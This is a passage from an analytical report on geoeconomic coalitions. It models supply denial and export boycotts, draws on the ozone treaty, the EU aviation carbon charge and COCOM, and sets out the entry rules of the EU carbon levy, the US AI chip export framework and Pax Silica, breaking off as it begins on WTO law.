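*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) also models the threat of refusing to buy. If a coalition lowers the price of everything a country exports by 2.5%, the country has to export about 2.6% more to pay for the same imports. This has the same effect as raising the price of every import by about 2.6%, including imports from countries outside the coalition. A refusal to sell raises the price of only the goods the coalition withholds.

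A refusal to buy also does more damage as the coalition's share grows. If the elasticity is 3 and a country has to sell the same quantity to its remaining foreign customers, losing half of its export market cuts its export price by about 21%, and losing 90% cuts it by about 54%.

The main difference between withholding an input and refusing a country's exports is how easily a coalition can reach a share of around 90%. To control that much of the demand for a country's exports, it would need nearly all of the country's trading partners. Sanctions on Russian energy failed to cut off Russia's revenue because two large buyers, China and India, did not join. In the market for data-centre GPUs, Nvidia alone has a share of about 90%.

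### Backfilling as a game among suppliers

A denial works only while every important supplier takes part. In another invented example, a target country spends $20 billion a year on an input. Two suppliers in different foreign countries each provide $9.9 billion of this, and domestic producers provide the remaining $0.2 billion. At an elasticity of 3, the input costs ten times as much if both foreign suppliers withhold it, but only 1.4 times as much if one does, because the other fills most of the gap.

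The second supplier's sales would then rise to about $19.6 billion. Suppose half of sales revenue is profit, and each supplier's government values a successful denial at $6 billion a year and a failed one at nothing. The table shows what one supplier's country gains, in billions of dollars a year.

| | The other supplier withholds | The other supplier sells |
|---|---|---|
| This supplier withholds | 6 | 0 |
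| This supplier sells | 9.8 | 5 |

Selling pays better whatever the other supplier does, so both sell, even though both countries would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the governments valued the denial more, at $12 billion, each would withhold as long as it trusted the other to do the same, because defecting would earn it only $9.8 billion.

Allies rarely value a denial equally. If one government values it at $12 billion and its partner at only $2 billion, the partner would rather both sold. To keep the partner from selling, the first government would have to threaten a penalty of more than $7.8 billion a year or offer an equivalent reward. Clayton and colleagues note that hegemons often hold coalitions together with such threats, as when Washington presses SWIFT to join its sanctions. Washington's power to end the exemption for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers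 is a similar threat.

A hegemon can threaten a foreign company or the company's government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of lithography machines, which Washington could keep out of China by threatening either ASML or the Dutch government. Threatening companies works well when there are many of them and each ignores how its compliance weakens the others. Threatening the government lets the hegemon use its leverage over one industry to change what another does. ASML has no competitors in the most advanced machines, so its compliance would not weaken other companies, which favours threatening the government.

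Suppliers can also sustain a denial when they face the same choice every year. Suppose that, in the original game, a supplier that defects earns $9.8 billion in the first year and then $5 billion in every later year because its partner starts selling too. A government then does better by withholding if it values next year's gains at more than about 79% of this year's. But the partner has to notice the defection, and secret sales through third countries are harder to punish. The denial may also become less valuable as the target learns to make the input itself.

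Coalition members have much less incentive to drop a tariff than to break a supply denial, because a member that drops a tariff loses revenue and, if it is a large importer, the terms-of-trade gain. Members of a climate club are instead tempted to weaken their own carbon price. Defection also does less damage to a tariff, since the remaining members can keep charging it, whereas a single large defector can undo most of a denial's effect.

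A supplier could raise money by taxing exports of the input instead of banning them. But the target would still get the input, so a tax would not work if the aim is to withhold it.

### Where AI chips fit the models badly

In these models, a threat comes with a demand that the target can meet, and the supplier gains from the concessions it wins. That describes a Gulf state accepting security rules in return for Nvidia chips reasonably well. The controls on China are closer to a punishment with no offer attached. The gap between *V* and *V*° still measures how much a denial hurts the target, but the supplier wins no concession and also loses the sales. Clayton and colleagues avoid this loss by assuming that the hegemon punishes one company at a time, each too small for its lost purchases to matter. China is too large a customer for this assumption to hold.

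They also assume that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the target wants at the same price. In the illustration, a rival with 10% of the market would have to increase its deliveries tenfold once the coalition withdrew. A chipmaker cannot do that quickly, because new factories take years to build and need machines that the coalition also controls. The rival would probably also raise its prices. A Chinese producer with a tenth of the market might therefore weaken the controls much less than the formula implies, at least at first.

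The calculations cover a medium term, in which companies can switch among existing suppliers but a country cannot build a new industry. But over a longer period, a denial can help the target's producers by giving them the whole home market. In the backfilling example, the home producers' potential sales rise from $0.2 billion to $20 billion if both foreign suppliers withhold. Clayton and colleagues leave time to build and competition between several hegemons for later research. Their model has only one hegemon, so nobody can retaliate by withholding a different input.

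Military value is even harder to include. The general version of the model lets a hegemon's government care directly about foreign activities such as military research, but the estimates of power count only the profits that targeted companies would lose. If chips make up 1% of a country's spending, a tenfold increase in their cost appears as a loss of around 2% to its economy. A government that believes advanced AI could decide a war would value cutting off that country's chips far more highly. It might accept large losses to keep the restriction in place, and the target might spend heavily to escape it.

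The published estimates give little information about AI chips. The main calculation groups all goods and non-financial services together and uses data from 2019, three years before the first broad chip controls. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping can hide control over particular inputs, such as China's control over rare earths. An estimate for AI chips would need an elasticity of substitution, which depends on how well a larger number of older chips can replace a few new ones. It would also have to count the chips a target already owns, which keep working after sales stop.

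## Historical cases: ozone, aviation emissions and Cold War technology controls

Real coalitions face lobbies, smugglers and quarrels between allies, which the models mostly leave out. Three well-documented cases show how these pressures work. The Montreal Protocol bound its member countries to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2012 the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions. Through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

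These cases are a biased sample because historians write about coalitions that conspicuously succeeded, collapsed or lasted. Threats that worked in private leave little record. Each outcome also had several causes, so the cases are better evidence of how leverage can work or fail than of how often it does.

### The ozone treaty and its trade bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and aerosols and to clean electronics. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The damage is the same wherever they escape, so governments could free-ride on each other's cuts, as they can with carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs, and later agreements required these countries to phase them out almost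 entirely by the end of 1995.

The Montreal Protocol used both market access and supply as leverage against non-members. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting these CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to refuse non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs.

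Another clause threatened an import ban on goods made with CFCs but containing none, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the treaty's technical experts advised against this ban because traces of the chemicals were often undetectable and, where they could be detected, very expensive to find. The EU's carbon levy has a similar problem, since nobody can tell by inspecting a steel bar how much carbon its maker released.

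The accounting rules gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80. From 1993, exports to non-members no longer counted as a deduction. If 20 of the 30 exported tonnes went to non-members, the country's recorded consumption rose to 100 tonnes, and it had to make deeper cuts at home unless those customers joined.

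A non-member could escape the bans without joining the treaty. The treaty's trade clause, published by the UN Environment Programme as *Article 4*, lets members trade with a non-member if their meeting finds that it complies fully with the treaty's controls and has submitted the data to prove it.

### Why countries joined the ozone treaty

Developing countries objected that the treaty would constrain their growth to solve a problem they had not caused. The treaty gave those with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but very few besides Mexico joined at first. India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then grew quickly.

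This sequence suggests that the trade threat alone could not bring in the largest developing countries. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the first import bans took effect in the same year that members agreed to the fund, and countries that joined afterwards were responding to both.

South Korea provides the best evidence that the trade threat worked. Its factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient, so a refusal to sell it CFCs would have done little harm. Korea also expected the cost of switching to exceed what the fund would pay. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened their access to the American and European markets. Korea joined in 1992, a year before members accepted that it was impractical to ban goods made with CFCs but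 not containing them. If the prospect of that ban persuaded Korea to join, it gave in to a threat that members could not have carried out.

In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre puts more weight on industry. She explains that the United States had restricted CFCs before the treaty, which pushed companies to look for substitutes. American producers expected stricter laws at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. Some of the main CFC makers also developed the replacements, so a worldwide phase-out would create customers for those replacements. Switching cost far less than many had predicted.

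Cheap substitutes explain why rich countries kept bringing their deadlines forward. They are a less convincing explanation for Korea, which still expected the switch to be expensive when it made its decision. The trade threat probably mattered most to countries with large export industries, while the fund probably mattered most to India and China. The OECD considered it impossible to separate the causes, but noted that the trade bans became more effective as each new member shrank the market left to outsiders. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the same mechanism makes countries join in waves.

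### Defection from the ozone treaty

The extra ten years allowed large increases in the use of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers). China's consumption nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled, both within the rules. The game-theory paper *Who will win the ozone game?* identifies this concession as a cause of instability, and in 2000 DeSombre still thought large developing countries might refuse to complete the phase-out.

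Smugglers also exploited the exemptions. Trade in recycled CFCs remained legal, so a seller could pass off newly made chemicals as recycled. In 1997 members agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of controlled chemicals, but illegal production continued long after that. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have stopped making, were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says the official reviews that followed exposed weaknesses in the treaty's institutions (EIA, 2025).

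The coalition has nonetheless held. Its members may withdraw, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that none has done so. Every state is now a member, so the bans on trade with non-members apply to almost no one.

Trade penalties probably would not work as well for carbon as they did for ozone. The economist Scott Barrett thinks the ozone treaty has lessons for climate negotiators, but he warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions strong enough to matter might lack credibility and legitimacy. CFCs were a narrow group of manufactured chemicals, whereas whole economies depend on fossil fuels, so joining a climate treaty would cost much more and a trade ban would do much more damage.

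### The EU's charge on foreign airlines

Four years after Barrett's warning, the EU tested a much milder penalty. It used access to its airports as leverage by bringing aviation into its Emissions Trading System from 1 January 2012. Airlines had to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted on flights to or from EU airports. The rule covered the entire flight, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London would owe allowances for emissions over the United States and the Atlantic.

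The charge was very small. If a passenger's share of a one-way transatlantic flight was half a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the airline received 85% of its allowances free, the airline would have to buy 0.075 of an allowance for that passenger. At the 2012 price of around €7 per allowance, that would cost about 50 cents.

Foreign governments objected mainly to the EU's claim of authority. In December 2011 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the law against a challenge by American airlines. China then forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, and India told its airlines not to submit emissions data. More than twenty governments met in Moscow in February 2012 and drew up possible countermeasures, including new charges on European airlines and a review of the agreements that allow them to fly abroad. Airbus executives complained that Beijing was holding up aircraft orders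 worth billions of dollars. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to bar American airlines from complying.

Most airlines cooperated with the first reporting requirement, though the European Commission said in May 2012 that eight Chinese and two Indian airlines had failed to submit their data. The EU therefore had considerable leverage over individual airlines, few of which wanted to lose access to Europe. It had much less leverage over governments, which could retaliate against European companies that had no part in the dispute.

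In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights between Europe and the rest of the world, and EU legislators approved the suspension in April 2013, days before airlines had to surrender their first allowances. No airline ever had to pay for an intercontinental flight. The EU kept the charge on flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines, and has repeatedly extended the exemption for intercontinental ones.

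The Commission presented the suspension as a chance for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air transport, to agree on a global scheme. ICAO adopted one in 2016, which requires airlines to offset part of the growth in their emissions but does not cap the total. The European threat may have hastened that agreement, as ICAO had discussed the subject for years without adopting a binding measure. But the threat of a trade conflict clearly made the EU retreat before it had gained anything in return.

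As in the club models, economic size seems to explain much of the outcome. China and the United States could threaten important European industries, and the EU had acted before it had a core large enough to withstand those threats. The fight also shows that governments can react strongly even to a small charge when they regard it as a precedent. In 2025, Washington similarly used threats against a planned global charge on shipping emissions.

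### How COCOM controlled technology

COCOM had the narrower purpose of preserving the Western lead in military technology. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and their number eventually reached seventeen. They met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military applications, such as computers and machine tools. Decisions required unanimity, and no treaty bound the members. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, explains that some governments wanted an informal arrangement so that they could play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

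Members could ask permission to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to serve a military purpose. As tensions eased in the 1970s, requests for exceptions rose to thousands a year. The United States allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. The United States also requested exceptions itself, which encouraged other members to request more, and some members ignored the rules.

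The lists also expanded during crises. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians discovered that trucks from a Soviet plant built with Western equipment had carried some of the troops. Washington then pressed its partners to restrict personal computers, including common commercial models. With a longer list, officials have more licences to review and companies have more sales to lose, so enforcement and support for the controls tend to weaken.

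The Soviet Union made little effort to meet any condition for readmission, since COCOM offered none that would open the whole list. Instead, it stole and smuggled foreign technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents around the world had orders to obtain it.

### The pipeline dispute and the Toshiba sale

COCOM's most public disputes were among its own members. In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and the United States responded with sanctions that covered oil and gas equipment. In June 1982 it extended them to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences. The extension hit European manufacturers with contracts for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, although COCOM's rules permitted the sales.

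European governments told their companies to ignore Washington and fulfil the contracts. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of President Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The United States could force a foreign company to choose between American law and a Soviet contract, but it struggled when the company's own government ordered it to deliver.

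A different failure came to light in 1987, when American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had new propellers that made them harder to track. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the state-owned Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling equipment that ended up in a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba had refused such requests until it learned that French companies were already selling similar machines.

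This is the backfilling game from the models, with the addition that evidence of even one competitor selling was enough to make Toshiba's own restraint look pointless. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, using access to the US market as leverage to repair a chokepoint coalition.

### What COCOM did to Soviet technology

Western military technology stayed ahead throughout the period, but historians disagree about how much of the lead was due to COCOM. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control programme, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics.

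Later estimates show how uncertain such figures are. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Its mid-1970s figure is at least double Mountain's estimate for roughly the same period. The two figures may measure different things, and both came from officials with a stake in the policy. Such officials have reason to say controls work if they are defending them, or to emphasize theft if they want stricter ones.

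Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy was a larger obstacle than COCOM. Installing unfamiliar equipment could make Soviet factory managers miss their production quotas. In chemicals, imported plants created lasting dependence on foreign suppliers instead of teaching Soviet companies to build their own. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

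Chinese companies have been much better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology, so Lind and Mastanduno expect today's controls to achieve less than COCOM did. They add that trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of the COCOM members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their comparison is persuasive about the cost to allies. It is less conclusive about the effect of denying China technology, because the chokepoints in chipmaking are tighter than most of those COCOM had. We can't tell from the Soviet case what happens when a country that is good at absorbing technology faces a much tighter embargo.

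COCOM outlasted most of its internal disputes, and its members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 participants, including Russia. They share a control list and exchange information, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow.

| | Ozone treaty | EU aviation charge | COCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
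| Who held the leverage | Rich countries with large markets and most CFC production | The EU, through its airports | The United States, its allies and their companies |
| Who defected | Smugglers and illegal producers | The EU itself suspended the charge | Companies, and governments that granted or ignored exceptions |
| Who objected, and how | Poorer states, which asked for money and time | China, India, the United States and others, with threats of retaliation | Mostly allies, over American rules for their companies |
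| How long it lasted | Since 1989 | Under a year for intercontinental flights | 45 years |

These cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the type of leverage, market access or supply chokepoints. The ozone treaty combined both with payments and aimed to admit everyone, the EU acted on aviation emissions without partners, and COCOM's members wanted to keep their target technologically behind. Nobody has tried each type separately on the same target, with the same partners and aim.

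### Satellites and encryption

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and deliberately reduced the accuracy of its civilian signal until May 2000. Civilian errors could reach about 100 metres, while American forces and selected allies had a precise signal. The EU approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, partly because Washington could still restrict GPS in a crisis, but Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016. China first invested in Galileo and then concentrated on its own system, BeiDou, which reached global coverage in 2020.

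The power to deny access was thus enough to motivate rivals even after the United States had stopped using it. This fits Clayton and colleagues' prediction that countries will pay for an alternative when they fear future coercion. But large military powers might have wanted their own systems anyway, and the Soviet Union had begun building one during the Cold War. Because of the long delays, the American system also stayed dominant for many years after its rivals had decided to replace it.

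Export rules affected satellite makers more quickly. Because American controls can apply to foreign products that contain American parts, foreign manufacturers had a reason to leave those parts out. Lind and Mastanduno report that such restrictions cut US companies' share of the world satellite market from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Demand for satellites also changed during those years, so the controls may not account for the entire fall.

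Encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it, was harder to contain because software is easy to copy. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, and companies generally sold foreigners versions with short, weak keys. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program that quickly spread abroad over the internet. Programmers in Australia, beyond the reach of American rules, wrote an encryption library that later became OpenSSL, which secures a large share of the world's websites. Washington relaxed most of the controls in 2000, after American companies had been losing sales while foreign users found the technology elsewhere.

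AI models fall somewhere between these two cases. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. It could do this because the models ran on computers under its control, much as Washington controls the GPS satellites. A developer gives up that control when it publishes its model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced plans in July to do this with its Kimi K3 model. Weights can be copied and downloaded but chips cannot, so the encryption precedent applies much more to published models than to the hardware they run on.

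## Entry rules: what an outsider must do to be let in

A country outside the ozone treaty could avoid the trade bans by proving that it met the treaty's controls. The entry rules of today's climate and AI coalitions differ in whether they offer a similar exemption, who decides if an outsider has qualified, and how easily that decision can change.

### Two ways out of the EU's carbon levy

The first way to reduce or avoid the CBAM charge is to deduct a carbon price paid abroad. Carbon taxes and the cost of allowances in an emissions trading system both count. Any rebate reduces the deduction. If a government charges its mills €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide and refunds €15 on exported steel, the importer can deduct only €5.

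The deduction does not make exporting cheaper. At the certificate price for early 2026, a mill that emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel would face a full charge of about €151 per tonne of steel. If its government imposed a carbon tax equal to the EU price, the European charge would fall to zero, but the mill would pay the same €151 at home and would also pay the tax on steel it sold elsewhere. The government would gain the revenue, so a steel industry may oppose a carbon price that its finance ministry wants.

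The second way to gain an exemption is for a country to link its emissions trading system fully with the EU's, so that companies in either system can use allowances from both. The EU exempts goods from a linked country if its producers get no larger rebates than European ones. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway qualify by taking part in the EU's own system, and Switzerland qualifies through a link. The Swiss link took nearly a decade to negotiate and bring into force, although Switzerland is a rich neighbour that already had a trading system. Britain and the EU agreed in May 2025 to work towards a link.

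A foreign government can work out in advance what a carbon price would save its exporters. The European Commission has some discretion, since it sets the detailed rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad and can add countries to the exemption list or remove them. The European Parliament or the member states can block a change to the list, and importers can challenge their bills in court. Outsiders have less control over linking their carbon markets to the EU's, because a link requires a treaty and the EU has no obligation to negotiate one.

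### A climate club with no penalty

The G7's Climate Club requires much less of its members. They commit to carrying out the Paris Agreement, which nearly every state had already joined, and to working together on cleaner industry. The club sets no minimum carbon price, and members put no tariff on outsiders. A government can therefore join largely by declaring its support, and loses little by staying out.

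Easy entry requirements help a club grow but make its membership a poor measure of its influence. Unger notes that Germany approached countries in the Global South directly to make the Climate Club more representative. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which her review also covers, had no coal power when they joined or were already well on the way to phasing it out. About 160 countries support the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but only a few have concrete plans. A club that demanded more would probably shrink unless it also penalized outsiders, as models of voluntary coalitions predict.

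### The three groups in the AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed entry rules for AI chips came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its earlier controls tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China and other restricted destinations. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also limited how many chips most other countries could accumulate, because training the most advanced models takes large clusters. The rule required a licence for every destination, with some exceptions.

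The favoured group consisted of 18 partners: Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, Norway and ten EU countries. Companies from these places could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to barred buyers or rent outsiders enough compute to train the largest models.

The barred group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The Bureau would presume that any application from them should be denied. The rules depended on a company's nationality as well as its location, so a Chinese-owned data centre in France could not use the French exemption.

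Every other country, from Poland to India and Brazil, was in the middle group and had a cap. The Bureau measured the caps in *total processing performance* (TPP), a unit that combines a chip's calculations per second with the precision of the numbers it uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's guide, cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is about 1,700 advanced chips. At that rate, the cap of 790 million TPP allowed each country about 50,000 chips in total from 2025 to 2027. The Bureau would normally approve licences below the cap and deny them above it.

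A country or company in the middle group had several ways to get more. The numbers of chips below use the same conversion.

| Route | Who had to act | Chips allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | The buyer and exporter | 1,700 per buyer per year | Certification and notice to the Bureau |
| Ordinary licence | The exporter | 50,000 per country through 2027 | Approval of each application |
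| Government assurances | The buyer's government | Up to about 100,000 per country through 2027 | A commitment to protect the chips in line with US security interests |
| National validated end user | A data-centre company | 100,000 per company in each country by late 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Approval and continuing security requirements |
| Universal validated end user | A company from the United States or a favoured partner | Up to 7% of the company's total AI compute in any one country | The same, with at most 25% outside the favoured countries |

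Under the validated-user routes, chips sent to an approved company did not count against its host country's cap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the security conditions for approval included FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and checks on owners, staff and suppliers. Applicants also had to disclose business with governments and militaries in the barred countries.

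The rule offered the middle group a good deal of access, but even a company that met every condition would stay behind the American leaders. The Bureau set the national allocations at about one generation, or 12 months, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

The Bureau planned to review the caps every year with the State, Defense and Energy departments. A foreign company that disagreed with a decision had little recourse, because the law behind US export controls exempts most of the Bureau's decisions from ordinary judicial review.

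Nobody knows whether these incentives would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it also removed the small-order exception and the data-centre authorization, so a company that had invested in qualifying could no longer use that route.

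### The argument over tiers

The risk of diversion differs between countries. Some have experienced customs services and strong export laws, while others make it easy to set up a shell company. The Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A single rule for every country would either burden low-risk buyers or leave high-risk ones unchecked. A cap also limits the damage when screening fails, and the offer of a higher cap gives governments a reason to tighten their controls.

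This is a good argument for treating countries differently, but it does not show that the Bureau put the right countries in each group. The Bureau's criteria for the favoured group were that the government had taken measures to prevent diversion, and that local conditions would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion is mostly about political alignment. The Bureau published no score or threshold for either criterion and described no procedure for moving up to the favoured group.

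In *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) note that Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania ranked below other EU members despite strongly supporting many American security initiatives. All EU members apply the same regulation on dual-use exports, but each enforces it separately. Poland's enforcement may have been weaker than Italy's, but the Bureau published no evidence of this. EU leaders also worried that the tiers would divide the single market, where a company can normally resell goods from Germany to Poland without restriction.

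A government that doesn't know why it ranked low cannot tell what to fix, which weakens the incentive that tiers are supposed to create. That problem remains even if some of the evidence is secret, or if alignment helps predict diversion because governments that care little about American security have less reason to chase smugglers. The conditions for validated companies were much more useful because they told applicants what to do. A better version of the rule would have published similar conditions for governments.

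### Pax Silica: easy to join, with few promises

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. It was designed by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), a supporter's essay, describes members as chosen partly for what they can contribute: the Gulf states have energy and capital, Japan makes specialty chemicals, and Israel designs chips. Taiwan has endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement.

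*Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to join in June. By then 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict AI regulation.

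Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reports that members sign a declaration of intent and plan to invest together, build trusted data centres and networks, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the declaration sets no chip quotas for members. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Pax Silica promised trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and had not yet attached licensing requirements.

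Membership does not guarantee easier access to chips. On 15 November 2026 Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which ten Pax Silica members agreed on what technology and infrastructure they should protect. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls including new licence requirements for advanced chips going to both countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The Bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, so the State Department's partners were dealing with other parts of the government when they wanted chips.

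Pax Silica may later adopt firmer terms. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the San Francisco Declaration, lists five proposed working groups, including ones on supply chain cooperation and security. If members agreed on common controls in those groups, joining could become more demanding and more valuable.

The EU attended the launch as a guest and did not join for another six months. Calcara and Meyers wrote in April that it was unclear whether Washington had excluded the EU or most member states had chosen not to sign. The Netherlands, whose lithography machines the coalition needs most, hesitated to join an American-led group that bypassed Brussels. In June the Commission signed for the EU, and the Netherlands and Germany joined the same week.

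The Commission presented the declaration as a non-binding political statement, according to Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, a Euronews report relayed by China's state-run Global Times. France was among the main sceptics. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip* (2026) treats the decision as part of the EU's plan for technological sovereignty, which the Commission had presented three weeks earlier. On this reading, Europe wants reliable partners while it builds its own chip and cloud industries. The EU did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November.

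### A worked example: steel and 100,000 chips

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a middle-income state with no carbon price wants to sell steel to the EU without paying a carbon charge and to import 100,000 AI chips. Its mills burn coal and emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel.

An outsider's steel mills can start by measuring their emissions and having them verified, so that importers don't have to use the EU's high default values. The government can then introduce a carbon tax. A tax of €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide would cut the full EU charge from about €151 to €111 per tonne of steel, and a tax at the EU price would remove it. Linking to the EU's emissions trading system would take many years, since the country would first have to build its own. Joining the Climate Club might bring technical help but would not reduce the charge. None of these steps would lift the EU's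 separate steel quotas, which in 2025 carried a 25% duty on imports above the limit.

How the state can get the chips depends on when it tries. In January 2025, ordinary licences would allow it half of the 100,000 it wants. Security assurances from its government could double that cap, leaving it fewer than 200 chips short, which a small order could cover. Alternatively, a local data-centre company could apply for validated status, which would give it room for all 100,000 by the end of the year. The state could also invite an American cloud company, but that company would own the chips and would need about 1.4 million worldwide for 100,000 to stay within the 7% limit.

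By mid-May these plans were pointless. The older American controls still applied, and under them Vietnam, for example, needed licences but Brazil did not. In Brazil's position, the state could buy all 100,000 chips without offering assurances if it had the money and Nvidia had the stock. In November 2026 Washington imposed a licence requirement on Brazil and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion. Brazil had gone from a cap to no cap to a licence requirement in under two years.

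The EU also changed its rules during that time, mainly by exempting small importers and delaying the sale of certificates. But a carbon tax that the state introduced in 2025 would still have reduced its exporters' bills for 2026. Only the steel route gave the government a reason to make a lasting change in policy, even though that route is expensive and the chip route was briefly free.

China, which the AI Diffusion Rule barred outright, also regained some access. Calcara and Meyers describe how Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in 2025, apparently as part of a deal over Chinese rare earths and reportedly for a 15% fee. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% fee. China regained access by bargaining, since no published rule set out conditions for it to meet.

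## Trade law rulings: the environmental and the security exceptions

A government that cannot or will not meet a coalition's terms can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised to limit taxes and restrictions on one another's trade. Their main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), restricts export bans as well as import charges, so it applies to both supply chokepoints and market access.

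A dispute starts with a request for talks. If these fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts, and the other side can block that request only once. The panel's report becomes binding when WTO members adopt it, which they do automatically unless one side appeals or every member opposes it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits of equal value, usually by raising tariffs.

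### The basic duties

| GATT rule | What a member promises | Measure most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article I, most-favoured-nation treatment | To give every member's goods the best terms it gives to similar goods from anywhere | A tariff on non-members, or an export ban on one country |
| Article II | To keep import duties under agreed ceilings | A club tariff |
| Article III, national treatment | To tax and regulate imports no more heavily than similar domestic goods | A carbon levy that is stricter than the carbon price at home |
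| Article XI | To avoid bans, quotas and restrictive licences on imports and exports | Chip export controls |

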